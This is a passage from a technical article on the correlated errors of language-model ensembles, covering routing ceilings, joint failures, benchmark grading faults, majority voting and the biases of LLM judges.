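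A large pool also raises the oracle's accuracy through lucky answers that no router can predict. If 37 models guess independently on a question with ten options, at least one is right 98% of the time, and the oracle gets credit even though no model knew the answer. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale when a model's answers vary between attempts. If two copies of a model each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, but a router that sees only the problem cannot do better than 50%.

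In *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) estimated that between 12% and 36% of the reported gap between routers and the oracle in pools of open models was noise from grading a single answer per model. Running each model several times on every question would separate the questions it can reliably solve from those it got right by chance.

### Why pairwise correlations do not determine β

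The error rates and the Pearson correlation together determine β for two models, but not for three. The table describes three pools of three models each, and every model is wrong on half the questions.

| Number of models wrong | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Two | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three (β) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Ceiling | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |

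Pool 1 has four questions. All three models are right on the first, and on each of the others a different model is right while the other two are wrong. Each model is therefore wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one of the four, the rate expected if their errors were independent (1/2 × 1/2). Every pairwise correlation is zero, and the three models are never all wrong on the same question.

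In Pool 3, all three models are wrong on the first question, and on each of the other three questions a different model is the only one wrong. Each model again fails on two of the four questions and each pair fails together on one, but now all three models also fail together on one question in four. In Pool 2, the three models' errors are fully independent, so all three fail together on 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the questions.

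Comparing models two at a time cannot distinguish the three pools. All three have the same Pearson correlation, tetrachoric correlation and error consistency, because these measures depend only on how often the two models in a pair are right or wrong together. Chen uses Pools 1 and 3 to make this point and describes the mathematics behind it as classical.

Pairwise data give an upper limit on how often every model is wrong, since all the models cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. In this example the limit is 25%, so the ceiling on routing accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. Counting the questions that every model gets wrong gives the exact ceiling and needs no extra model calls, because calculating the correlations already requires the graded answers.

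### Common shocks

A common shock is an event that makes every model fail at once. All the models might receive the same wrong document, for example, or a question might refer to a figure that nobody supplied. In the simplest model, a share π of the questions has such a shock, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. For m models,

β = π + (1 − π)·α^m

The second term shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, but the first does not change. This is Eckhardt and Lee's theory with θ equal to 1 on a share π of the questions and α on the rest.

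The Gaussian copula, which earlier sections used to define the tetrachoric correlation, behaves very differently in large pools. Suppose π is 5% and α is 20%. Each model fails on 24% of questions, any two fail together on 8.8%, and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.29. Someone who has only the pairwise data could fit a copula to these numbers and use it to predict β.

| Models in the pool | True β | β predicted by the copula |
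|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.03% |

The copula is exact for pairs of models because it is fitted to be. In larger groups, each model's own noise gives it some chance of answering correctly, however hard the shared factor makes the question, and with enough models one of them will. A true common shock would instead make every model fail. Chen notes that credit analysts already knew this weakness from using Gaussian copulas to estimate how many borrowers would default together.

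Real shocks may make errors more likely without making them certain. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on a yes-or-no question. A hidden shared failure changes every worker's error rate, and the workers then err independently at the new rate. If the failure occurs on 10% of questions and raises the error rate to 80%, all nine are wrong on 10% × 0.8⁹, or about 1.3% of questions. If it makes errors certain, the figure is 10%. The share of questions that every model in a large pool gets wrong therefore depends heavily on whether the shock makes errors certain or only more likely.

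In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (September 2026), Zinner deliberately imposed a shock by giving eight model deployments corrupted inputs to repair. When each deployment received its own randomly chosen corruption, the average failure rate was 59.23%, and all eight failed on 4.59% of the items. When all eight received the same corruption, the average failure rate was almost unchanged at 59.91%, but the all-wrong rate rose to 6.98%. The size of the increase is uncertain because the study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result and the inputs were synthetic. It is still a good example of why average accuracy gives little information about β.

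The frequency of such shocks in ordinary use is harder to establish. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) examined 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498, but after adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. That suggests shared difficulty explains most of the overlap. However, the adjustment has the same weakness as Goel and colleagues' difficulty check. If every model misses a question because of a common falsehood or a wrong answer key, the question is treated as merely very hard.

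### A study of 67 models and its correction

In June 2026, Chen reported that current models share such failures. Chen gave the same questions to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems from MATH-500, so β was 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs predicted only 2.1%, and the shortfall grew as Chen added models, as would be expected if common shocks caused some of the errors.

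Two other tests seemed to confirm this. All 18 models Chen tested failed the same five of 63 competitive programming problems. Chen also gave the models science questions from GPQA without the answer options. All 18 failed the same 10 of 79 questions, although at least one model in every pool had answered each multiple-choice version correctly. Chen concluded that open-ended questions produce shared failures that a multiple-choice format hides.

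*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), Chen's web page for the study, carries a correction from September that overturns all three of these findings. An audit found evaluation errors in all 17 of the mathematics questions. Sixteen had grading defects, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other involved an answer that had been cut off. The corrected β is 0 out of 330.

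The programming failures disappeared once the grader used special checkers for problems with more than one correct output. Most of the 10 science questions were impossible to answer without their multiple-choice options. Of the 54 questions that passed a screen for this, none was missed by every model in either format, although four would have been under a stricter rule that required all five AI judges to accept an answer. The only question in the study that every model still gets wrong is one of 124 from MMLU-Pro.

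The precautions Chen took in June did not cover these faults. For the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. This excluded problems whose grader rejected the reference solution, but not those whose grader rejected a different correct output. For the science test, Chen measured how well the five judges agreed, which doesn't show whether the question makes sense. Chen also calculated confidence intervals for how far the copula fell short, but these account only for chance in the choice of questions and models, not for faulty reference answers.

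An incorrect reference answer is a perfect common shock, because every model is certain to be marked wrong, including models that agree on the correct answer. A copula cannot reproduce this pattern. The mathematics Chen used to interpret the pattern was sound, and so are the ceiling and the three-model example. But the pattern can show only that something made all the models fail at once, and someone has to read the questions to find out what it was.

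The audit changed more than the 17 questions. It reduced the oracle's gain over the best model from 11.2 points in June (94.8% against 83.6%) to 1.2 points (100% against 98.8%). Correcting the 17 questions alone could not have reduced the gain. In the invented pair, for example, suppose 50 of the 140 joint failures were grading errors and both models were actually right. Correcting them would raise the models' accuracies to 75% and 87%, raise the ceiling to 91% and lower the Pearson correlation from 0.49 to 0.39. The oracle's gain would still be four points, because the best model's accuracy and the ceiling would rise by the same amount.

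The fall from 11.2 points to 1.2 must therefore come from questions on which some models had received credit and the best one had not. The grader probably accepted some correct answers and rejected others because of their format. If so, most of an oracle's apparent advantage came from picking answers in the accepted format.

### How much of the gain routers capture

The text-only router mentioned earlier also comes from Chen's June paper. On questions it had not seen in training, it captured about 9% of the oracle's gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The September page gives no new result for this router. If the same grading faults affected its training labels, part of the gain it missed never existed, and it may have learned the wrong patterns from the remaining labels. The result is therefore poor evidence about what routers can do. The trial with GPT-5-nano and Claude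 Opus 4.8, in which a cascade beat random escalation by 12.1 points, is open to similar doubt because it also dates from June.

Lucky guesses make the other large gain in the June paper hard to interpret. On multiple-choice GPQA, the best of 52 models scored 84.6%, and at least one model was right on every question, so the oracle's gain was 15.4 points. But each question has only four options, and if 52 models guessed at random, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million. An oracle score of 100% was therefore close to inevitable, and it is little evidence of how many questions a router could send to a model that knows the answer.

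The poor router result has some independent support. According to iCompaas' *Routing research*, a digest of papers on the subject, Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings in October 2026. At the same cost, none did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models, and some did worse by more than 10 points. The paper lists blindness to difficulty as one of the failure patterns. Results for routers that choose before any model has answered do not apply directly to cascades.

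Chen concludes on the corrected page that, with the grading fixed, the ceiling is high and the obstacle is knowing which model to trust on each question. This fits both findings, but it applies to large pools of models. When a pair of models both fail on the same 25% of questions, the ceiling is an obstacle too.

### A test for the largest possible gain

An operator can estimate the ceiling before building a router by running every model on a sample of labelled questions and counting those that all of them miss. The count comes from a sample, so the true β could be higher or lower. Chen's test turns the count into an upper limit on the gain from any system that returns one of the models' answers. It has three steps:

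1. From K all-wrong questions out of n, calculate the lowest β that is reasonably consistent with the data, β_lo. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions.
2. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the best model's accuracy, a_lo.
3. The gain is at most (1 − β_lo) − a_lo, with at least 95% confidence.

Both limits are deliberately set to make it harder for the operator to rule out a gain from routing. A lower β raises the ceiling on the accuracy that routing can reach, and a lower accuracy for the best model leaves more room beneath that ceiling.

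In the audited MATH-500 run, K is 0 and n is 330, so β_lo is 0 and the data cannot exclude a ceiling of 100%. The best model was right on 98.8% of the questions, or 326 of them. However, it is the best of 67 models on this particular sample, so its score probably includes some luck. Chen allows for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error equally among the 67 candidates. That lowers a_lo to 0.952, and the result is

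largest gain not excluded = (1 − 0) − 0.952 = 0.048

A test of 330 questions cannot rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points, although the measured gain is only 1.2. If Chen had named one model in advance and found the same score, the lower limit on that score would have been about 96.9% and the largest possible gain 3.1 points. The other 1.7 points come from picking the best of 67 models after seeing the results. With ten times as many questions and the same error rates, the largest possible gain for the best of 67 would still be about two points.

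β may be above zero even if the observed count is zero. Zero out of 330 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would receive 11,000 that no model in the pool could answer.

A two-model cascade allows a more direct approach. The oracle's gain is the share of questions that the large model gets wrong and the small one gets right, so the operator can count those questions and calculate an interval for that share. This avoids combining two separate limits, each with its own safety margin. Pishehvar and colleagues' results imply 22 such cases among 250 problems, or 8.8%, and the upper end of a 95% interval is about 13%.

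No version of the test protects against faulty grading. With the June count of 17, the test would have lowered the ceiling because correct answers had been marked wrong. The sample also has to resemble the operator's real requests, and published benchmarks may not.

### Faulty questions on other benchmarks

Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, also had faulty questions, as MATH-500 did. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician with PhD-level training go through every problem twice. They edited 647 (14.6%) and also tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer, including 61 that depended on an image, 115 that asked for a proof and 54 that asked for an estimate.

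One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the benchmark includes no figure. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the diagram, and the automatic judge marked the response wrong because the reference answer was 23. Any other model that sensibly asked for the diagram would also be marked wrong. On another problem, which asked for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but the judge marked it wrong too.

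Graders can also make mistakes on sound questions. Ballon and colleagues had both GPT-5 mini and the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, mark the same answers from five models. Experts then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 of them, the benchmark itself was at fault, usually because its reference answer was wrong or incomplete. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it did not recognise that two expressions were equal.

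The gap between the judges was widest on the hardest problems. Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest tier and 12 points lower on the hardest. A grader that makes more mistakes on hard questions adds false failures where one would expect several models to fail, so an analyst could easily mistake them for shared errors caused by difficulty.

In programming, the hidden tests that check a solution can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software tasks that OpenAI had earlier recommended. An automated review with human oversight found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line but the hidden tests require two, so a model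 that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Broken tasks do not always produce joint failures. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which would be impossible if every model failed on the broken 30%. Some of the faulty tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Lenient tests count some joint failures as passes, so correcting the benchmark could raise β or lower it.

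GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Pishehvar and colleagues used, also has known defects. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab worked with a version of 997 questions, 88 of which human reviewers had found invalid. They also checked by hand how a public leaderboard graded the first 100 questions and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grading. For instance, a grader that accepted only "4" would reject "$4.00". After the benchmark was revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

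Pishehvar and colleagues may have used a better grader. But their larger model got only 48.4% of these school problems right, and both models failed on 107 of the 250, so it would be worth reading the answers to those 107 before treating that number as a limit on what the pair can achieve.

The Stanford researchers also developed a way to find faulty questions without reading them all. On a sound test, models that get one question right should tend to do well on the others. Their method flags questions that break this pattern, such as one that weak models answer correctly and strong models miss. Experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions as invalid. If every model gets a question wrong, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate, so the method cannot flag the questions that determine β. There are usually few enough of those to read one by one.

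### The 160 questions that 37 models missed

The corrections are also relevant to an older result that seemed to show models failing as a group. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) analysed the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 of them, about 1.3%, which Bradley called universal errors.

On each of those questions, Bradley measured the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, that share would have been about 23%. The observed shares were spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, so the models agreed far more than they would by chance, though not completely on many questions.

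Bradley examined the seven questions with the strongest agreement. All 37 models gave the same answer on one of them, and 36 did on each of the other six. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The models agreed on these six because their shared answer was correct or at least defensible. Bradley considered these questions exceptional and thought that the official answer was the only correct one in most cases.

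After Chen's audit, that second judgement looks less reliable. Bradley reports the outcome of a check for only seven of the 160 questions, so the official answers to the other 153 may be wrong. Six of the seven were flawed, but Bradley chose them for their extreme agreement, so this 86% rate can't be applied to all 160. A wrong answer key tends to produce extreme agreement, since models that solve the problem all arrive at the same true answer. Questions with lower agreement are more likely to be sound, but some could still be flawed, because models may well scatter over several options when a question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information.

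Real shared errors are also plausible here. In another experiment, Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages and repeated each one 1,200 times. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It often still strongly favored one option when Bradley removed the question and left only the options. If several models favor the same wrong option for such reasons, they will all get the question wrong even though its answer key is correct.

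The 160 questions are therefore an upper limit on true joint failures in that pool, not counting any that a faulty answer key hid by marking a wrong answer correct. Removing the six known faults leaves the rate at about 1.3%. In Chen's newer pool, there was one MMLU-Pro question out of 124 that every model got wrong, and Bradley's rate implies one or two. Raters who assessed that question blind judged it ambiguous.

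## Why adding models and voting helps less than expected

In large pools of current models, at least one model usually gives the right answer, but the system still has to identify which one. The simplest method is to take a vote and return the most common answer. Voting works very well if the models make independent mistakes. Real models share so many mistakes that most of the benefit disappears, and a vote often does worse than the best model in the pool.

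### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The online book chapter *Borrowed Judgment* gives the modern version. If the judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each with 70% accuracy and independent errors. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With five models the figure is 83.7%, and with fifteen it is 95%. By the same theorem, voting lowers accuracy when each model is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more models lowers accuracy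 further.

On questions with more than two options, the right answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common answer. Fifteen models that are each right 40% of the time can still do well by voting if their wrong answers are spread over three options. If all the wrong answers fall on the same option, the vote is usually wrong.

Independence here requires more than zero correlation between each pair of models. In the three pools of three models described earlier, every model was wrong on half the questions and every pairwise correlation was zero. Yet if the questions have two options, a majority vote is right on 25% of them in Pool 1, 50% in Pool 2 and 75% in Pool 3. Pool 1 has the worst vote even though its oracle is always right, because two wrong models outvote the right one on three-quarters of the questions.

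### Averaging correlated estimates

When the answers are numbers, an operator can average them. Suppose the error of each of k models has variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is k variances of σ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

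In the study of rough estimates by 15 small models, errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, averaging one answer from each of 15 equally good models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21%, compared with 74% if the errors were independent. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would be only as accurate as averaging 1/0.59, or about 1.7, independent ones. Averaging three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.78, close to what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, is about as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts.

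The formula covers only variance. If every model overestimates by 10%, so does their average.

Returns also diminish quickly. Going from k models to k + 1 lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)), so the third model removes a third as much as the second. Chen's June paper turns this into a rule for when to stop. If removing one unit of variance is worth λ and each model costs c, the next model pays for itself as long as

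k(k + 1) ≤ λσ²(1 − ρ)/c

Suppose λσ²/c is 40. With uncorrelated errors, the operator should use six models. With a correlation of 0.8, the right number is three.

### The error floor for an unlimited vote

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a similar floor for yes-or-no questions. They used the Gaussian copula from earlier sections, in which the hidden difficulty of a question for model j is

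D_j = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξ_j

Here U is the difficulty all the models share, ξ_j is noise specific to model j, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A model with accuracy α fails when D_j exceeds t = Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

For any given question, U is the same for every model and only the noise differs. If √ρ·U is below t, each model has a better than even chance of being right. By Condorcet's theorem, an unlimited number of them will then reach the right answer. If √ρ·U is above t, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority will be wrong. The vote therefore fails exactly when U exceeds t/√ρ, which happens with probability

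error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

| Latent correlation ρ | Floor if each model is 80% accurate | Floor if each model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.78 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Voting among models that each have a 20% error rate reduces the error rate only to 17% when the correlation between models is 0.78, even with an unlimited number of models. Turkmen and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the answers can do better, assuming, among other things, that all the models are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated.

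The ρ in this formula is the tetrachoric correlation. In the invented example it is 0.75, which gives an error floor of 16.6% for models with 80% accuracy. Using the example's Pearson correlation of 0.49 by mistake would give a floor of 11.5% and overstate the benefit of voting.

The vote's error rate has this floor even though the same copula predicts that the models in a large pool are almost never all wrong. On a very hard question, an oracle can pick one of the few correct answers, but there are too few to change the result of a vote.

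Turkmen and colleagues tested the copula on twelve models that judged whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. They fitted it to pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.55, and it closely reproduced how often larger numbers of models failed together. This agrees with Chen's corrected results, in which the common failures the copula had seemed to miss turned out to be grading errors.

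### How a vote can lose to its best member

Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x), the probability that a randomly drawn model gets question x wrong, allows a more general account that does not assume a normal distribution. Suppose a question has two options and the models err independently on it. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if θ(x) is below one half and 0 if it is above.

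For example, let θ be 10% on four fifths of the questions and 70% on the rest.

| Number of models | Majority right | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 81.0% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% | 100% |

Voting helps at first because it corrects occasional mistakes on the easier questions. With five models, few of those mistakes remain, and adding more models mainly outvotes the lucky correct answers on the hard questions. Those answers still count as successes for the oracle, which is almost always right with fifteen models. The vote of fifteen models is less accurate than a single model with 85% accuracy.

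In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. All fifteen were right on 95 questions, and at least one was right on 300 (98.4%), which is the score of an oracle that always picks a correct model when there is one. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 276 right (90.5%), but a majority vote of all fifteen got only 257 right (84.3%).

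Manrique and colleagues blame shared misconceptions because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't report what this figure would be by chance, which could be well above one third. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and a question that two models missed would average 67% if they chose at random among three wrong options.

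The hardest questions suggest several reasons for the agreement. All the models got the same five questions wrong. On two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a concrete option instead. The third depended on a missing document, the fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a disputed legal doctrine. One question that only one model got right had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Some of these problems are faults in the test, so not all the shared errors come from shared misconceptions.

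Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with, although the paper concludes that it does not help. The vote scored almost ten points above the fifteen models' average of 74.6%, which is the expected score of a model chosen at random. It beat eleven of the models and lost to the top four. An operator with no way to compare the models would therefore have gained a lot from voting. But an operator with 305 graded questions could have identified Gemini as the best model, because its lead over every other model was statistically significant. The paper also concludes that no unsupervised method of combining answers can recover the models' collective knowledge, but it reports only a vote that weights every model equally, which is too little evidence for that conclusion.

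Giving every model an equal vote can lower accuracy even when errors are uncorrelated. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, all independently. When the strong model is right, both weak ones are wrong 9% of the time and outvote it. When it is wrong, both weak ones are right 49% of the time and correct it. The majority is therefore right on 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.49 = 86.8% of questions, about three points below the strong model alone.

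In the June paper, Chen measured this on all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of fifteen real models. On average, a majority vote was ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions, and two points less accurate on questions that most models could answer. Groups with less correlated errors seemed to do somewhat better, but the groups shared so many models that Chen could not rule out chance. Weak models often fail on different questions from strong ones, so including them makes a group look diverse without making its votes more accurate.

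### Choosing models by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models' errors are independent and the operator combines their answers optimally, the best group of k models is the k most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, the second most accurate model may add almost nothing to the first.

Their alternative uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a model that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of it. A second model that always gives the same answer as the first removes no more uncertainty. The method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds whichever model removes the most remaining uncertainty. It needs labelled examples to estimate these amounts.

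When the pattern of errors does not depend on which answer is right, the information gained from adding model j to a group S is

gain = I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)

Y is the right answer, the X terms are the models' answers, and the E terms record whether those answers are wrong. The first term is larger for more accurate models. The second lowers the total for a model whose answers can be predicted from the group's, and many methods for choosing diverse models use only these two terms. The last term is added, so a predictable relationship between errors can make a group more informative.

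In an artificial example, model A is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, B on 60% and C on 56%. C's errors correlate positively with those of both A and B. But B and C give the same answer whenever A is right and different answers whenever A is wrong. Anyone who knew this could be right every time by keeping A's answer when B and C agree and reversing it when they disagree. A majority vote of the three doesn't use this pattern and would be right only 48% of the time. The correlated errors are useful here because their pattern is known and stable.

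Turkmen and colleagues used a lookup table to exploit such patterns when combining answers. The table records which answer was more often right in the labelled examples for each combination of yes and no answers from the chosen models. It can return an answer that no model gave, so the ceiling of 1 − β does not apply to it.

They tested the method on three datasets. Two were sets of multiple-choice questions, the medical test MedMCQA and MMLU, which they converted into yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer. The third, IMDB, involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each time, they used 80% of the examples to choose the models and build the table, and the rest for testing. The single-model error rates come from one run and the others are averages over several, so small differences mean little.

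| Dataset | Best single model | Most accurate models together | Models chosen by information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (groups of five) | 16.9% error | 17.0% error | 16.3% error |
| MMLU (groups of six) | 15.0% error | 14.9% error | 14.1% error |

Combining the most accurate models gave almost no improvement over using the best one alone. On MedMCQA, selecting by accuracy gave GPT-5-chat and then three more OpenAI models, whose errors had latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. Selecting by information gave GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correlations between models from different companies were about 0.4 to 0.5. Even so, making five or six calls per question improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over the best single model.

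The last term in the formula mainly kept weak models out of the group. Without it, the method chose GPT-4.1-nano third on both datasets, though that model was only 66.8% accurate on the medical questions. Its answers differed from those of the stronger models largely because they were wrong. On the medical questions, the error rate of groups chosen this way levelled off at about 17.3%.

The method brought only modest gains on IMDB, where individual models were 91% to 96% accurate and the average latent correlation was 0.90. The high correlation may explain this. Under the error-floor formula, combining an unlimited number of models with a 6% error rate at that correlation could reduce the error rate only to 5.1%.

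Using all thirteen available models was worse than using a few. On MMLU, the error rose to about 17.1%, higher than for GPT-4.1 alone. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 combinations, but there were only 8,000 examples for building the table. Many combinations appeared rarely or never, so their entries were little better than guesses. This problem comes from the small sample and would occur even if the extra models' answers added useful information.

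### Repeated answers from one model

Operators can also use voting with a single model by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This removes random errors, but a model that usually makes a particular mistake will still make it in most of its answers.

Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) had Google's Minerva model attempt each problem in the MATH benchmark 256 times. At least one attempt was right on 84.5% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 43.4%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. In one of its analyses, only about a third of the sampled answers were correct. When one wrong answer is more common than the right one, a single sample is still sometimes right, but a vote over many samples almost always picks a wrong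 answer.

Errors should be less correlated between different models than between repeated answers from the same model, and Chen tested whether that helps in a June paper. Chen used six models with fairly similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, between 74% and 86.5%, to keep weak models from lowering the mixed group's accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between different models. Chen then compared three answers from different models with three separate answers from the best one.

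The mixed answers were more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. Chen repeated the comparison 60 times, dividing the same stored answers differently each time, and the mixed answers were more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis, one favourable division had given an advantage of 5.5 points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the method. Because the 60 comparisons reuse the same questions and models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across 60 new experiments would be.

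On MATH-500, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage fell to 2 points and was not statistically significant. The variance formula predicts a drop, because mixing helps less when the models are more alike.

Chen's September correction, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, gives no revised results for any of these votes. The 2.7-point advantage is probably the safest result, because it comes from multiple-choice questions. The MATH-500 comparison used the faulty reference answers and needs to be rerun. It is unclear how much of the ten-point loss in unequal groups would remain after a full regrading.

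### Votes and mixtures that do gain

Weighting the votes can stop weak models from outvoting a strong one. If errors are independent and a question has two options, each model's vote should be weighted in proportion to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, while one with 70% accuracy has a weight of 0.85. Two weak models together have a weight of 1.70, too little to overrule the strong one, so the weighted vote is 90% accurate, compared with 86.8% for the equal vote.

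With four weak models, the weighted vote overrules the strong model only when all four disagree with it. Accuracy rises to 91.7%, compared with 89% for an equal vote of the same five models. But the weights assume that the models' errors are independent. If the four weak models share a misconception, the vote will count it as four separate pieces of evidence and overrule the strong model.

Equal votes can improve accuracy when every model is strong, but the gain can be small. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions, tested majority votes on 359 multiple-choice items. The best single model scored 90.0%, as did a vote of the top three. Votes of the top five and top seven both scored 91.1%, a gain of about four questions. At least one model answered correctly on all but one question, so the highest possible score from choosing among their answers was 99.7%, and voting gained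 only 1.1 of the 9.7 points available. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), an equal combination of three AI graders made 156 errors, while the best grader alone made 154.

*SLM-MUX* (2025) reports larger benefits from combining small models with complementary abilities. Its method returns the answer of whichever model has the highest confidence score and needs no additional training. This is a form of routing in which all the models answer first, so one model with high confidence can override several with low confidence. *SLM-MUX* reports better results than self-consistency, debate between models, and mixture-of-agents, in which models write new answers after reading one another's. It attributes this to small models being poor at correcting each other's answers, so discussion can spread a mistake that selection would have excluded.

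Collaboration may also help less as individual models improve. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single AI agents with groups, using the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Turkmen and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as finding that coordination brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold applies to agents that divide up work and exchange messages, which can fail in ways that a simple vote cannot.

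## When the second model grades or checks the first

A second model can also check an answer instead of replacing it. Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, review their code and label their training examples, because people are too slow and expensive to do all of it. The checker helps only if it detects the first model's mistakes, and it will probably miss those it would have made itself.

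Suppose the large model in the invented example checks each of the small model's answers by answering the question itself and comparing the two. It approves the 750 answers on which the models agree, including the 90 that are wrong. The check therefore misses 30% of the small model's 300 mistakes, and it also rejects 40 correct answers.

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, a model can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, however hard they were to find. On such tasks, a checker can catch mistakes it would have made itself. Seeing a proposed answer helps less with questions of fact or judgement.

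### Judges that overrate weaker models

If a judge's own answers serve as the answer key, the resulting score differs from the true one by

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

The judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake as the model, and marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. When the large model judges the small one, the small model scores 75% instead of its true 70%. It gains 9 points from questions where both models give the same wrong answer, and loses 4 from harms, where the small model is right and the large one is wrong. When the small model judges the large one, the large model scores 75% instead of 82%, because it gains the same 9 points but loses 16 on questions that only it gets right.

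Shared errors cause the inflation. If the two models' errors were independent and every question had four equally tempting options, the large model would score the small one at 59%, 11 points too low.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the two leaderboards described earlier. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge on Helm, and the most accurate model with each architecture on Hugging Face. The judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Several also gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

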